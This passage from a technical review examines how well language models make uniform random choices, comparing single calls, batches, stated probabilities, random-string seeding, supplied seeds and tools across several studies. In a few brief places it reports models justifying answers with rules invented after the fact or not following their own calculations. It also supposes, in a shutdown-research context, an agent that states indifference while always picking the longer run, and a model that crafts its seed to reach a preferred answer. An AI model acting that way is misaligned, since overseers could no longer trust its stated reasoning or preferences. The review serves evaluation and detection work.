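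The researchers call a model a D-model (for deterministic) if it gives one token nearly all the probability at each position, and an E-model (for exploratory) if its token probabilities resemble the requested frequencies. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 were D-models. Mistral Small, Gemma 2 9B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were E-models. The table shows their averages for the flatter target, converted to TV.

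| Group | TV between the finished list and the target | Average TV between one position's probabilities and the target |
|---|---|---|
| D-models | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| E-models | 0.14 | 0.43 |

Both groups produced lists with roughly the right totals, but the D-models put almost all the probability on one number at each step. The researchers tested whether these models were making up for numbers they had used too rarely so far, and found almost no correlation. They suspect the models follow some kind of overall plan but have not tested this. In both groups, numbers with a higher requested frequency generally got a higher token probability, and the models tended to overshoot on the most frequent number. Even the E-models' probabilities were more concentrated than the target.

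Raising the temperature spread the E-models' probabilities more than the D-models', as the odds formula predicts. With only two possible tokens, a temperature of 2 lowers a probability of 90 per cent to 75 per cent, but lowers 99.99 per cent only to about 99 per cent.

These labels describe how a model writes a list and may not apply to independent calls. GPT-4o is labeled an E-model here, but it nearly always repeated one number in the independent calls that Jang and colleagues made.

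### Differences between machines

At low temperatures, a model's most frequent answer can depend on the computer that runs it, because different hardware and number formats round the numbers in the model's calculations differently. If two answers are nearly tied, rounding might turn a 0.05-nat lead for the first into a 0.05-nat lead for the second. At a temperature of 1, the first answer's share would then fall from 51 to 49 per cent, which hardly anyone would notice. At 0.1 it would fall from 62 to 38 per cent, and at a temperature of 0 from 100 per cent to zero.

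Ansari ran the same models, prompts and settings on a computer with an Nvidia graphics card and on a Mac Mini, which used different 16-bit number formats. At a temperature of zero, the two machines gave the same answer in 117 of 125 cases and different answers in the other eight. At 0.8, they agreed on the most likely number 97.8 per cent of the time, and when they disagreed, the distributions were usually similar. Top-p also magnifies small differences, because rounding can push a token over the cut-off. In the Qwen3-0.6B case above, 11 numbers were possible on the second machine instead of five.

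Longer replies diverge far more often because one changed token alters everything after it. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared two 16-bit formats on the same hardware at temperature zero. Depending on the model and benchmark, 49 to 100 per cent of prompts produced different text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that results also varied with the type and number of graphics processors and the number of requests the system processed together. A 32-bit format nearly removed the variation.

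The same prompt may produce different answers even at a temperature of zero. This variation does not satisfy an instruction to choose uniformly at random, because nothing makes the options equally likely.

### Equalising the options or drawing outside the model

Ansari recommends that programs with access to a model's scores renormalise them over the valid options and draw from the resulting distribution. This rules out invalid answers but doesn't remove the bias. The tuned version of gemma-3-4b, for example, would still nearly always answer 17.

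To make the choice uniform, the program must replace the probabilities of the valid options with equal ones. If each of the N options is a single token, each gets a probability of 1/N. With longer answers, the program gives each possible next token a probability proportional to the number of valid answers that continue with it, as in the digit-by-digit example. The sampler must then draw at a temperature of 1 with top-p and top-k off. The result is exactly uniform, apart from rounding, but the model no longer influences the choice. A program that knows the options could instead pick one with an ordinary random number generator and pass the result to the model, as Ansari advises for closed models.

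Many commercial models allow only one of these remedies, an outside draw. Anthropic tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k when they use Claude Fable 5.2. According to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, although GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when reasoning is switched off. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message returned when developers request token probabilities from reasoning models.

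Letting a model run the random number generator itself can still produce biased choices. In the server patrol study, Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python code. The models called a standard random function but did not set its seed, the starting value that determines its output. The system that ran the code apparently started from the same state each time, so separate calls kept returning the same result. Telling the models to use the current time as the seed fixed this for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 did not always follow the instruction, and calls made at almost the same moment could still favour certain numbers. Gu and colleagues propose giving models a sampler that keeps its state between calls.

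Even a good random generator doesn't help if the model matches outputs to options only after seeing the output, as GPT-5.5 often did with the clock in the test of leisure activities. It is safest for the surrounding software to set the list of options, draw one at random and tell the model which it drew.

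## Asking for many choices at once, or for the probabilities

A model that gives the same number in nearly every independent call can often write a well-balanced list of a hundred numbers when asked for them all at once. It can also state the correct probability of each option, leaving another program to make the pick. Both methods usually bring the totals much closer to uniform than single picks do, but a balanced list can be easier to predict than a random one.

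Asking for a batch of numbers differs from making independent calls because each choice in a batch can depend on the numbers the model has already written. After a 7, the model can give 7 a lower probability and the other numbers a higher one, so the number it picks most often in independent calls need not dominate the list.

### The same models under both kinds of request

In January 2026, Zhao and colleagues published a comparison of the two kinds of request on 11 models, including GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked for random numbers from 15 probability distributions, either 1,000 numbers in one reply or one number in each of 1,000 calls. Only one distribution was uniform, covering the decimals between 0 and 1. The others included the bell curve and a coin with a 70/30 bias.

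When the models were asked for many choices at once, GPT-4o did best, passing a statistical test on 6 of the 15 distributions, while the median model passed on one. When each choice came from an independent call, 10 of the 11 models passed on none, and the other passed only on the 70/30 coin.

For the uniform distribution, the researchers measured error as the average distance the answers would have to move to match the target. The errors ranged from about 0.01 to 0.19 in batches and from 0.15 to 0.51 in independent calls. A perfect generator would have an average error of about 0.01 with 1,000 numbers, so the best batches had essentially no measurable bias. A model would get an error of 0.15 by spreading all its answers evenly between 0.3 and 0.7. The worst error, 0.51, is close to what a model would get by always answering 0 or always answering 1.

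Zhao and colleagues summarise this as an increase from about 0.01 to about 0.15, but those are the best scores for each kind of request. The ranges overlap, so a batch from one model can be worse than single answers from another. The two prompts also differ slightly in wording, as only the batch prompt describes the model as a random number generator.

Separate calls also gave uneven results in more practical tasks. In 1,000 separate calls, the researchers asked for a medical multiple-choice question with the correct answer placed uniformly at random among A, B, C and D. GPT-4o put it at B in 46.8 per cent of questions and at D in 5.5 per cent. The open model GPT-OSS-120B put it at C in 54.6 per cent and at A in 4.5 per cent. In another task, models described a person wearing a coat in one of seven colours, which should have been equally common. Llama 3.3 made 96 per cent of the coats green.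 The researchers didn't try asking for many questions or descriptions in one reply, which might have balanced the results.

### Perfect totals in a predictable list

Suppose a model told to make ten independent uniform choices from the digits 0 to 9 writes them in a shuffled order:

4, 9, 1, 7, 0, 3, 8, 5, 2, 6

If a model's list of ten digits contains each digit once, its total variation distance (TV) from uniform is zero. But anyone who knows that the model never repeats a digit can predict the last one with certainty after reading the first nine. With independent uniform draws, the best guess would be right only 10 per cent of the time.

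The earlier places are partly predictable too. When m digits remain, a guess at the next one is right with probability 1/m, even if the shuffle itself is perfectly fair. Averaged over the ten places, the success rate is

(1/10) × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2 + 1) = 0.29

which is almost three times the rate for independent draws. The list also contains less randomness. A fair shuffle of ten digits has an entropy of log₂ 10!, or 21.8 bits, while ten independent draws have 10 × log₂ 10, or 33.2 bits.

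Ten independent, uniform draws from the ten digits leave out about a third of the digits on average, and include all ten only about once in 2,800 tries. A list of ten in which each digit appears exactly once is therefore a reason to doubt that the choices were independent.

West and Potts found this kind of avoidance when they asked for ten random whole numbers from 0 to 10. They tested the base version of Llama 3.1 and the same four tuned versions as in their single-number test, at both sizes. Every tuned model most often gave a list with no repeats, which independent draws would produce only about once in 650 tries. Three repeats was the most common outcome for both the base models and a true random generator.

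Avoiding repeats helped even out the totals. Among the 70-billion-parameter models, three of the four tuned versions had more uniform totals (chi-square values of 18 to 23) than the base model (29). All four had been much further from uniform than the base model when each call asked for one number. At 8 billion parameters, the base model still had the most even totals.

If a list has no repeats, a person who has read the first nine numbers has only two candidates left for the tenth. In some of the tuned models' lists, certain numbers also tended to appear in certain places. This pattern was strong in Meta's own tuned version and in the DPO and full versions of Tulu, but weak in the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning.

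Avoiding repeats is a fault only if the choices are supposed to be independent. Someone who wants to put ten speakers in a random order needs a list without repeats. The test is then whether all possible orders are equally likely, and equal totals for each speaker can't show this.

### Calls that include earlier answers

Software can also make one call per choice and include the earlier answers in each prompt. Gu and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, asking it to choose uniformly from the digits 0 to 9. When the prompt included all the previous answers, the totals for each digit came reasonably close to uniform.

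The choices still weren't independent. Their autocorrelation was small but negative at shifts of one to ten places, because the model tended to move away from recent values. Balancing the counts could produce a similar pattern. If a model wrote shuffled blocks of the ten digits, any two places in the same block would have a correlation of −1/9. The effect would fade as the shift approached ten, since fewer pairs would fall in the same block. But Gu and colleagues also found that the next digit tended to be far from the current one in value, which balancing alone would not explain.

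Including only the last answer worked much worse. Gemini mostly alternated between low digits (1 or 2) and a high one (7), so the autocorrelation changed sign each time the lag increased by one. Apparently, the model could move away from its last answer but could not tell which digits it had used too often.

Keeping a history is also slower, because each call has to wait for the previous answer, while a thousand independent calls can run at the same time.

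A batch request returns many choices at once, but the first has no earlier choices to balance against. Gu and colleagues repeated their batch requests and found that neither the first nor the second value followed the target distribution across batches. Someone who asks for ten random numbers and uses only the first is therefore likely to get a biased choice, even if the ten are well balanced as a group.

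### How long the list should be

In UnpredictaBench, the benchmark of mostly non-uniform random processes, Abaskohi and colleagues compared single answers with lists of 10 and 35 answers. They combined the lists until they had 100 values for each task, then applied the usual test. The table shows the percentage of text and code tasks that each model passed.

| Model | One value per call | Lists of 10 | Lists of 35 |
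|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 120B | 34.9% | 52.0% | 41.2% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 16.3% | 30.7% | 26.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 6.3% | 23.9% | 24.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5.1% | 4.0% | 1.3% |

Asking for lists of ten helped three of the four models considerably. Longer lists reduced the gain for Nemotron and Ministral and made little difference to OLMo. Llama did worse with either length, and the researchers suggest it repeated values or wrote impossible ones as the list went on.

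The results also depend on how many values the test uses. With 20 values, lists of 35 lowered the scores of every model except OLMo, by 6 to 16 percentage points. Twenty values can all come from one list, so a pattern in that list, such as a run of small numbers, may have nothing to offset it. The test doesn't check whether the values are independent, so even the large gains with 100 values show only that the totals improved.

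Very long lists cause other problems. Abaskohi and colleagues stopped at 35 values because, when asked for more, models kept skipping some or ending early. Gu and colleagues, who asked for 1,024 values, also found that models often wrote the wrong number.

Zhao and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 for lists of 50 to 2,000 values and found that the error rose steadily beyond 1,000. They describe this as a competition between correction, in which the model uses its earlier answers to fix its totals, and drift, in which errors build up over a long reply. But they define correction as the largest drop so far from the error at the shortest length, and drift as the rise from the lowest error so far. Any series of errors can be divided this way, so the division doesn't explain the rise.

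That test used a bell curve and the 70/30 coin, so it doesn't show where a uniform list would start to get worse. The researchers also report that error rose gradually as the number of independent calls grew. Expected error can't rise this way if the model and its settings stay the same, so chance or a change in the service may have caused the increase.

### Redrawing part of a list

*Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (Choi, Gouk and Whitammer, June 2026) adapts Gibbs sampling, a statistical technique that redraws part of a set of values at a time while keeping the rest fixed. The method is meant to produce more even totals than independent calls and less correlation between choices than a batch.

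In their main test, the model had to choose uniformly from the whole numbers 0 to 99. The software kept a set of 16 numbers. In each round it removed four, shuffled the other 12, showed them to the model as earlier draws and asked for four more. After 100 warm-up rounds, the software recorded the whole set once every eight rounds. Collecting 256 numbers this way takes 228 calls, compared with 256 independent calls or a single batch request.

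The model can still balance its choice against other numbers, but the shuffling hides the order in which it produced them, so it is harder to continue a pattern such as a cycle that repeats every ten places. As long as every number keeps some chance of selection, the first set of numbers doesn't affect the long-run result.

With the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, independent calls were strongly biased and batches were strongly autocorrelated. The new method was closer to uniform than the independent calls and less autocorrelated than the batches. Choi and colleagues found the same pattern with a base 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. In the instruction-tuned versions, the new method corrected only part of the bias.

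The method can only be as good as the model's redraws. It would work perfectly if the model redrew each number uniformly, regardless of the others, but a model that could do that wouldn't need the method. A biased model carries some of its bias into every round. It may also avoid the 12 numbers it is shown, which would leave too few repeats within each set.

The researchers also tested two variants for instruction-tuned models in which an ordinary random number generator proposes a replacement for one number. In the first, the model picks the more plausible of the old and new numbers. In the second, it decides whether to bet on one of them at a stated price. When the target is uniform, a good result from either variant is weak evidence about the model. The proposals are already uniform, so a model that accepted half of them regardless of the numbers would still produce uniform results.

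### Twenty answers, or a set of probabilities

Besides the reworded instructions described earlier, Jang and colleagues tested two other forms of request on GPT-4o, using the same five tasks, two of which require a uniform choice. In the first (V8), they made ten calls for each task and asked for a list of 20 answers in each call. In the second (V9), they made one call at a temperature of zero and asked for the probability of each option in JSON, a standard data format. They then used NumPy, a numerical library for Python, to make 200 random draws from those probabilities.

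| Request | TV, 1–5 | TV, coin | Mean TV, all five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per call | 0.743 | 0.475 | 0.52 |
| Lists of 20 answers (V8) | 0.000 | 0.045 | 0.03 |
| Stated probabilities and an outside draw (V9) | 0.045 | 0.020 | 0.03 |

Asking for many choices at once and asking for the probabilities both nearly eliminated the error, while the best of the seven corrections to the single-answer prompt left a mean TV of 0.43. Both forms worked almost equally well on the three unequal targets, where neither had a TV above 0.05.

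The list's score of exactly zero for the numbers 1 to 5 shows that the choices weren't independent. It means each number came up exactly 40 times in 200 answers, which would happen only about once in 28,500 tries with independent uniform draws. The simplest explanation is that every list contained each number four times. If so, the first 19 answers in a list determined the twentieth.

The outside draw has a slightly higher TV on this task because its draws really are random. A perfect generator would average a TV of about 0.06 with 200 draws from five options, so the score of 0.045 is no sign of bias.

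Instruction tuning also harmed lists far less than single answers. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote lists of 20 numbers from 1 to 5, the base version had a TV of 0.05 and the tuned version 0.02. With one number per call, the base version had a TV of 0.11 and the tuned version 0.45. The tuned model could still produce each number about equally often, but only when it wrote many answers together.

A model needs very little knowledge to state the probabilities for a uniform choice among five options. The prompt already says the options are equally likely, so the model only has to write 0.2 five times.

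Stating probabilities is harder when the prompt doesn't supply them. In the survey study, researchers asked GPT-4o to estimate how the American public had answered each of 100 questions. Its estimates had an average TV of 0.22 from the real answers, compared with 0.46 for the simulated respondents. Even on the 25 questions where its estimates were least accurate, their TV was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the simulation. This is good evidence that asking for probabilities can recover information missing from single answers, although the real answers were not uniform.

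### Whether the model has chosen at random

Jang and colleagues point out that the randomness in an ordinary call also comes from outside the model. On this view, using NumPy isn't cheating, because it only changes which program draws the answer, and the model still has to provide the right probabilities.

An ordinary sampler draws from the model's own token probabilities, whereas NumPy draws from probabilities the model has written as text. As the 70/30 test showed, GPT-4o can state the right probabilities and still give the same answer every time.

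A reply that lists five probabilities doesn't follow an instruction to pick one option, because it contains no pick. The model and the outside program together do follow it if the stated probabilities are equal and the program draws properly. For a raffle, only the combination matters. This setup also makes some kinds of bias easier to detect, because anyone can check the stated probabilities. And since the model writes them before the draw, it can't invent a rule after seeing the result, as GPT-5.5 often did with the clock.

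The distinction matters more for the shutdown research, which defines a lack of preference by how an agent chooses. An agent could state a probability of 0.5 for each run length and still take the longer one every time. Researchers would have to observe its choices or let the outside draw decide for it, but they would learn little about the agent's own preferences from the draw.

When a model makes 20 picks in one answer, choosing each option equally often doesn't make any particular pick random. A program can fix this by drawing one of the 20 picks at random. Each option's chance then equals its share of the list, so a balanced list gives a uniform choice. This is mainly useful when the model has to invent the options, though the program can't draw an option the model left out.

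## Reasoning, random strings and supplied seeds

Reasoning before answering helps a model choose uniformly when it has something random to compute with, such as a long string of characters it writes itself, a random number supplied in the prompt, or the output of a tool. Reasoning alone does not make the choices uniform. Sampling the reasoning tokens provides plenty of randomness, but the model usually reaches a step where it just names a number or an option, and that step is as biased as a direct answer.

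### A biased number between 0 and 1

The "written algorithm", one of the seven corrections to GPT-4o's prompt, shows what goes wrong. Jang and colleagues told the model to write out the cumulative probabilities, draw a number u between 0 and 1, and give the option whose range contains u. For an even choice from 1 to 5, a u below 0.2 means 1, a u from 0.2 to 0.4 means 2, and so on. This method gives each option exactly its intended probability if u is uniform.

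The researchers then collected the 200 values of u that GPT-4o had written for each task. A uniform u would average 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.29.

| Task | Average u | Standard deviation | Range of u | Answers that match u | TV from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even choice, 1–5 | 0.465 | 0.166 | 0.12–0.87 | 37.5% | 0.700 |
| Fair coin | 0.451 | 0.185 | 0.12–0.74 | 99.5% | 0.435 |
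| 70/30 choice | 0.460 | 0.059 | 0.23–0.65 | 100% | 0.300 |

The clearest case is the 70/30 task, where GPT-4o applied the rule correctly in all 200 replies but always wrote a u below 0.70, so it always answered A. It failed at the coin task in much the same way, although the published spread of u implies a slightly less lopsided split than its answers show.

In most replies on the numbers 1 to 5, GPT-4o also did not follow its own calculation, writing a u that corresponded to one number and then giving another. The TV of 0.700 means that one number made up 90 per cent of the answers.

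### Thinking on and off

Gu and colleagues tested whether long reasoning caused the bias by switching it off in Qwen3 models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It can't be switched off in Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro. The choices were biased with or without reasoning. Qwen3-8B did worse without it, answering 42 every time when told to choose uniformly from 1 to 100.

With thinking off, the researchers could also read the first token's probabilities when models chose a digit from 0 to 9. Qwen3-8B put 97 per cent of its probability on two digits, which gives a TV of 0.77 out of a possible 0.90. OLMo 3 7B Think put 69 per cent on the digit 3, for a TV of 0.65. Both tuned models were therefore biased before they wrote any reasoning, and much more so than their base versions, which had TVs of about 0.12 and 0.11.

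Qwen3-8B's digits were also very uneven with thinking on, as the comparison with Qwen3-32B showed. The paper gives no TV for those digits, so it is hard to say how much thinking helped.

In one example, the summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's thinking refers to an internal random number generator, which the model does not have. The first choice in the summary is 7 and the last is 3, but the model's final answer is 8. Gu and colleagues suggest that the model is overthinking. The mismatch might also come from the summary, since users do not see the full reasoning.

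In another example, Qwen3-14B used a real algorithm to pick a letter of the alphabet. It squared 1234 to get 1,522,756, took the digits 2275 from the middle, divided by 26 and used the remainder, 13, to choose the letter m. These steps always lead from 1234 to m, so the result was only as random as the choice of 1234, which is one of the easiest four-digit numbers to guess. When the researchers told models to invent a starting number for a random number generator, the models again favoured certain numbers.

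### String Seed of Thought

Misaki and Akiba found a way for a model to produce a better starting point. In String Seed of Thought, the model first writes a complex random string and then uses the whole string to make its choice. The prompt leaves the details of the calculation to the model. When the options were equally likely, DeepSeek-R1 usually did the following:

1. Write a random string.
2. Look up the code number of each character in ASCII, a standard numbering of characters, and add the numbers up.
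3. Divide the sum by the number of options and keep the remainder.
4. Choose the option with that number, counting from 0.

For example, the invented string "k7#Q" can determine a choice among rock (0), paper (1) and scissors (2). Its character codes are 107, 55, 35 and 81, which add up to 278. Dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 2, so the choice is scissors. If the last character had been R, with code 82, the sum would have been 279 and the choice would have been rock.

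In a coin flip that Misaki and Akiba print in full, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 32 characters. Thirteen of them had odd codes, so the sum of all 32 codes was odd and the answer was tails.

The sampler still supplies the randomness. A string has an advantage over GPT-4o's u because the final choice depends on dozens of characters instead of one short number. A model may start most of its strings with a 7, but that does little harm if the other characters vary.

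### Why adding characters removes bias

A theorem in the paper puts a limit on the bias that remains. Suppose there are N options, where N is a prime number, and the model picks the characters independently. For each character i, take the remainder after dividing its code by N, and let dᵢ be the TV between the distribution of that remainder and the uniform one. Then, for a string of n characters,

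TV ≤ ½ √(N − 1) × (2d₁) × (2d₂) × … × (2dₙ) + sampling error

A coin flip shows why the biases multiply. Suppose the result depends on whether the sum of the character codes is odd or even, and each code is odd 60 per cent of the time, so d is 0.1. The sum of two codes is odd only if exactly one of them is odd, which has probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.48. The TV falls from 0.10 to 0.02, which matches the formula's ½ × 0.2 × 0.2. Each further character divides the TV by five again.

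With three options and a bias of 0.2 per character, the bound starts at ½√2 (about 0.707) and is multiplied by 0.4 once for every character.

| Characters in the string | Bound on TV, before sampling error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.283 |
| 2 | 0.113 |
| 3 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.00007 |

The bound shrinks only if most characters have a d below 0.5. A character that never varies neither helps nor hurts, because adding a constant only relabels the options.

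Sampling error soon becomes much larger than the remaining bias. For three options and 100 calls, the theorem's second term, which accounts for sampling error, is about 0.15 at 95 per cent confidence. That is about 20 times the bias of 0.007 that remains after five characters.

The assumption of independence is the weak point, since each character a language model generates depends on the ones before it. Misaki and Akiba checked 5,000 of DeepSeek-R1's strings, which averaged 45 characters. They compared how often each pair of remainders occurred with how often it would occur if the characters were independent. The dependence between neighbouring characters was weak, with a total variation distance (TV) between the observed and expected frequencies of 0.016 for two options, 0.028 for three and 0.065 for nine.

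However, longer patterns are easy to see in the two strings that the paper prints for coin tasks. Both cycle through a symbol, a lowercase letter, a capital and a digit, in that order. Both contain a group that starts with "!p", followed by one that starts with "@z", and neither repeats a digit. The theorem therefore explains why the method can work, but doesn't guarantee that it will for a particular model. A second theorem allows characters to depend on one another, but it requires a formula picked at random from a suitable family, so someone still has to make a random choice.

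### Results on five models

Misaki and Akiba tested five models on a fair coin and an even choice between rock, paper and scissors, with ten runs of 100 independent calls for each. The table shows their main measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, in thousandths. On this scale, a model that always gave the same answer would score 216 on the coin and 318 on the three-way choice.

| Model | Coin, ordinary prompt | Coin, random string | Three options, ordinary prompt | Three options, random string |
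|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.97 | 2.91 | 136.03 | 15.33 |
| GPT-4o | 15.56 | 4.41 | 60.55 | 7.09 |
| o4-mini (high) | 3.30 | 0.94 | 67.14 | 10.34 |
| QwQ-32B | 2.43 | 3.39 | 104.64 | 1.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.09 | 3.03 | 106.30 | 4.98 |
| Ordinary random generator | 1.85 | 1.85 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

With three options, the string reduced the divergence by 85 to 98 per cent. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 came so close to the random generator that 1,000 calls aren't enough to distinguish them clearly from it. DeepSeek-V3 still had a noticeable bias, with an average TV of 0.143 compared with 0.066 for the generator.

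The ordinary prompt also told the models to think carefully before answering, so the gain came from the string and not from reasoning alone. Reasoning alone is unreliable. With the ordinary prompt, QwQ-32B's coin flips were as even as the generator's, but its three-way choices had a TV of 0.438 out of a possible 0.667.

QwQ-32B's coin flips were the only result in the table that got worse with the string. The increase from 2.43 to 3.39 is well within chance, as both figures varied by nearly 5 from run to run. Misaki and Akiba still looked for a cause in 1,000 further replies and found that 947 of the strings started with a 7. In 50 replies, the model used only the first character to decide. The 45 of these with strings starting with 7 gave 43 tails and 2 heads. This flaw is real but small, since 41 more tails than heads in 1,000 flips shifts the split by only about two percentage points.

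In the earlier test of DeepSeek-R1 with 2 to 64 options, the method stayed close to the random generator throughout. It helped much less with decimals between 0 and 1. The largest gap between the answers and a uniform distribution fell from 0.220 to 0.187, whereas with a true random generator this gap would average about 0.09 for 100 answers. The paper describes the change as an improvement, but a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would still usually reject the hypothesis that the answers are uniform.

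In a more practical test, the model played ten strong rock-paper-scissors programs that look for patterns in an opponent's moves. Each match had 100 games, and the programs could see all earlier moves, but the model could not. With the random string, the model's average score was close to zero, the expected score for a perfectly random player. It lost more when the prompt only told it to play an equilibrium strategy, and more still when it could choose freely. Ten matches is a small sample, but these opponents would have exploited predictable sequences as well as uneven move totals.

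### Longer strings, longer reasoning and smaller models

By the bound alone, longer strings would always be better. Misaki and Akiba tested this with DeepSeek-R1 on a harder task with nine options, one of which should be chosen 36 per cent of the time and the others 8 per cent each.

| Requested length of the string | TV from target |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.446 |
| 16 | 0.222 |
| 24 | 0.141 |
| 32 | 0.151 |
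| 64 | 0.244 |
| 128 | 0.264 |

A random generator scored 0.128, so 24 characters were nearly enough to match it. The researchers think results got worse with longer strings because the model made more arithmetic mistakes. The best length for an even choice may differ, since the unequal task often led the model to use a more complicated calculation that depends on the order of the characters.

Longer reasoning also helped. The researchers had another model, s1.1-32B, write a random string and use it to derive a whole number from 0 to 127. The numbers became more evenly distributed as the researchers increased the length of its reasoning from 512 to 30,000 tokens.

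A related experiment is less convincing. At a temperature of zero, longer reasoning produced strings that were harder to compress, which Misaki and Akiba take as evidence that reasoning alone can generate randomness. But each prompt included the earlier strings, so no prompt was repeated, and the experiment didn't test whether the model's answer to the same prompt would vary. A model could return the same hard-to-compress string every time it received that prompt.

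Small models had mixed results. The table again shows the divergence in thousandths, first with the ordinary prompt and then with the random string. All five models reasoned before answering.

| Model | Coin | Three options |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20.8 → 106.7 | 305.6 → 259.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.4 → 7.5 | 31.2 → 55.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.9 → 7.4 | 66.5 → 7.7 |
| Qwen3-thinking-4B | 93.3 → 10.9 | 189.8 → 5.0 |
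| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.7 → 0.4 | 123.1 → 4.7 |

The method made Qwen3-4B worse on both tasks, but it worked well for Qwen3-thinking-4B, a model of the same size with more training in reasoning. The ability to carry out the calculation therefore seems to matter more than model size.

With DeepSeek-R1, a much shorter prompt worked about as well as the full one. Misaki and Akiba stress that the prompt must tell the model to write out how it uses the string. Otherwise, a reasoning model may make up a derivation without using the string, much as GPT-4o wrote a u and then did not use it.

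### A random number in the prompt

Software can also supply the randomness. Gu and colleagues put a fresh random number between 0 and 1 in each prompt and asked the model to use it to sample from a distribution. In one example, Qwen3-32B received 0.6394 and had to choose from seven colours. It multiplied the number by 7 to get 4.48, rounded down to 4 and picked purple, the colour at position 4 when counting from 0.

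This is the same kind of rule that GPT-4o applied to its own u. With a properly random number, the rule worked for every Qwen3 model with at least 4 billion parameters. When the models chose digits from 0 to 9, the chi-square p-value was 0.00 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 0.0002 for the 1.7-billion one, but 0.23 for all four larger models. The larger models' p-values most likely match because they all received the same list of random numbers and converted every one correctly.

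The larger models could also choose among four directions with unequal probabilities. Converting the number into a draw from a bell curve was harder, and among the Qwen3 models, only those with at least 8 billion parameters could do it.

When Misaki and Akiba put a new random string in each prompt, DeepSeek-R1's choices also became more even. When the target probabilities were unequal, the model did better with strings it had written itself. The researchers think it writes strings whose length and characters make the arithmetic easier.

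Like random rewording, a supplied number is most useful when the options or their probabilities emerge only while the model is working, so the software has no complete list to draw from. For instance, an agent that finds three equally good routes halfway through a task could use a supplied number to choose among them.

### Running a random number generator by hand

Gu and colleagues also gave models the code of a simple random number generator and a starting number, or seed, and told them to work out the result without running any code. To choose a digit, the generator calculates

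state = (1,103,515,245 × seed + 12,345) mod 2³¹

and takes the last digit of the state. "Mod" means the remainder after division. With a seed of 1000, the state is 1,856,145,921, so the digit is 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro got this right in a printed example.

| Model | Correct digits | Correct decimals (within 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21.3% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.6% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.5% | 97.8% |
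| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 92.3% |

Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced digits that passed the chi-square test with a p-value of 1.00. Qwen3-4B narrowly failed, with a p-value of 0.02. Gemini 2.5 Flash's digits passed, but its decimals failed badly.

A p-value of 1.00 is suspicious because truly random digits are rarely spread so evenly. The seeds probably explain it. Gu and colleagues suggest using the call number plus a constant as the seed, so the seed rises by one with each call. The state then rises by 1,103,515,245, and drops by 2³¹ (2,147,483,648) whenever it would reach that value. Those two numbers end in 5 and 8, so the chosen digit moves up by 5 or 7 each time, wrapping from 9 to 0. Seeds of 1000, 1001 and 1002 give 1, 8 and 3.

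Anyone who knows the previous digit can narrow the next one to two candidates, even though the digits appear almost equally often overall. Unpredictable seeds would fix this, but software that can supply them already has a good source of randomness.

Models struggle with the calculation when they have to use the generator twice. The code uses two random numbers to draw from a bell curve, and the state after the first is the starting point for the second. The first multiplication involves a small seed such as 1746, but the second multiplies two numbers of about nine or ten digits each, and models usually got that product wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell below 5 per cent.

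A uniform choice needs only one number, so it avoids the large multiplication as long as every call gets a new small seed. A model that had to continue from its previous state would face it on the second choice. Gu and colleagues also consider the method too computationally demanding for agents that make random choices often. The model has to write out long arithmetic for each choice, while an ordinary computer does the same calculation almost instantly.

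### Random draws from a tool

A tool makes the draw and does the arithmetic instead of the model, but it can still fail by restarting from the same state in every call, as Gemini's Python tool did.

Misaki and Akiba compared all three sources of randomness on the open-ended requests they had used to test paraphrasing. They again counted how many of DeepSeek-R1's eight answers to each request were distinct.

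| Source of randomness | Different answers, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| None added | 4.70 |
| Tool that returns random numbers or strings | 5.72 |
| Random string supplied in the prompt | 6.00 |
| Random string written by the model | 6.19 |

The tool came last of the three mainly because DeepSeek-R1 often called it with the wrong function name or inputs. That is a weakness of one model from 2025, so it is poor evidence about tools in general. The scores also measure variety, not whether every answer was equally likely.

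A model using String Seed of Thought writes the string before it works out the rule, so it could still pick a rule that favours one option, as GPT-5.5 did with the clock. Misaki and Akiba used options that a model has little reason to care about, such as common English words, so their results don't show how the method would perform when the model has a preference.

A developer can reduce the risk by specifying the formula and the order of the options in the prompt. Software can then recompute the answer from the string and reject any reply that doesn't match. This check still can't detect whether the model wrote the string to reach a particular answer.
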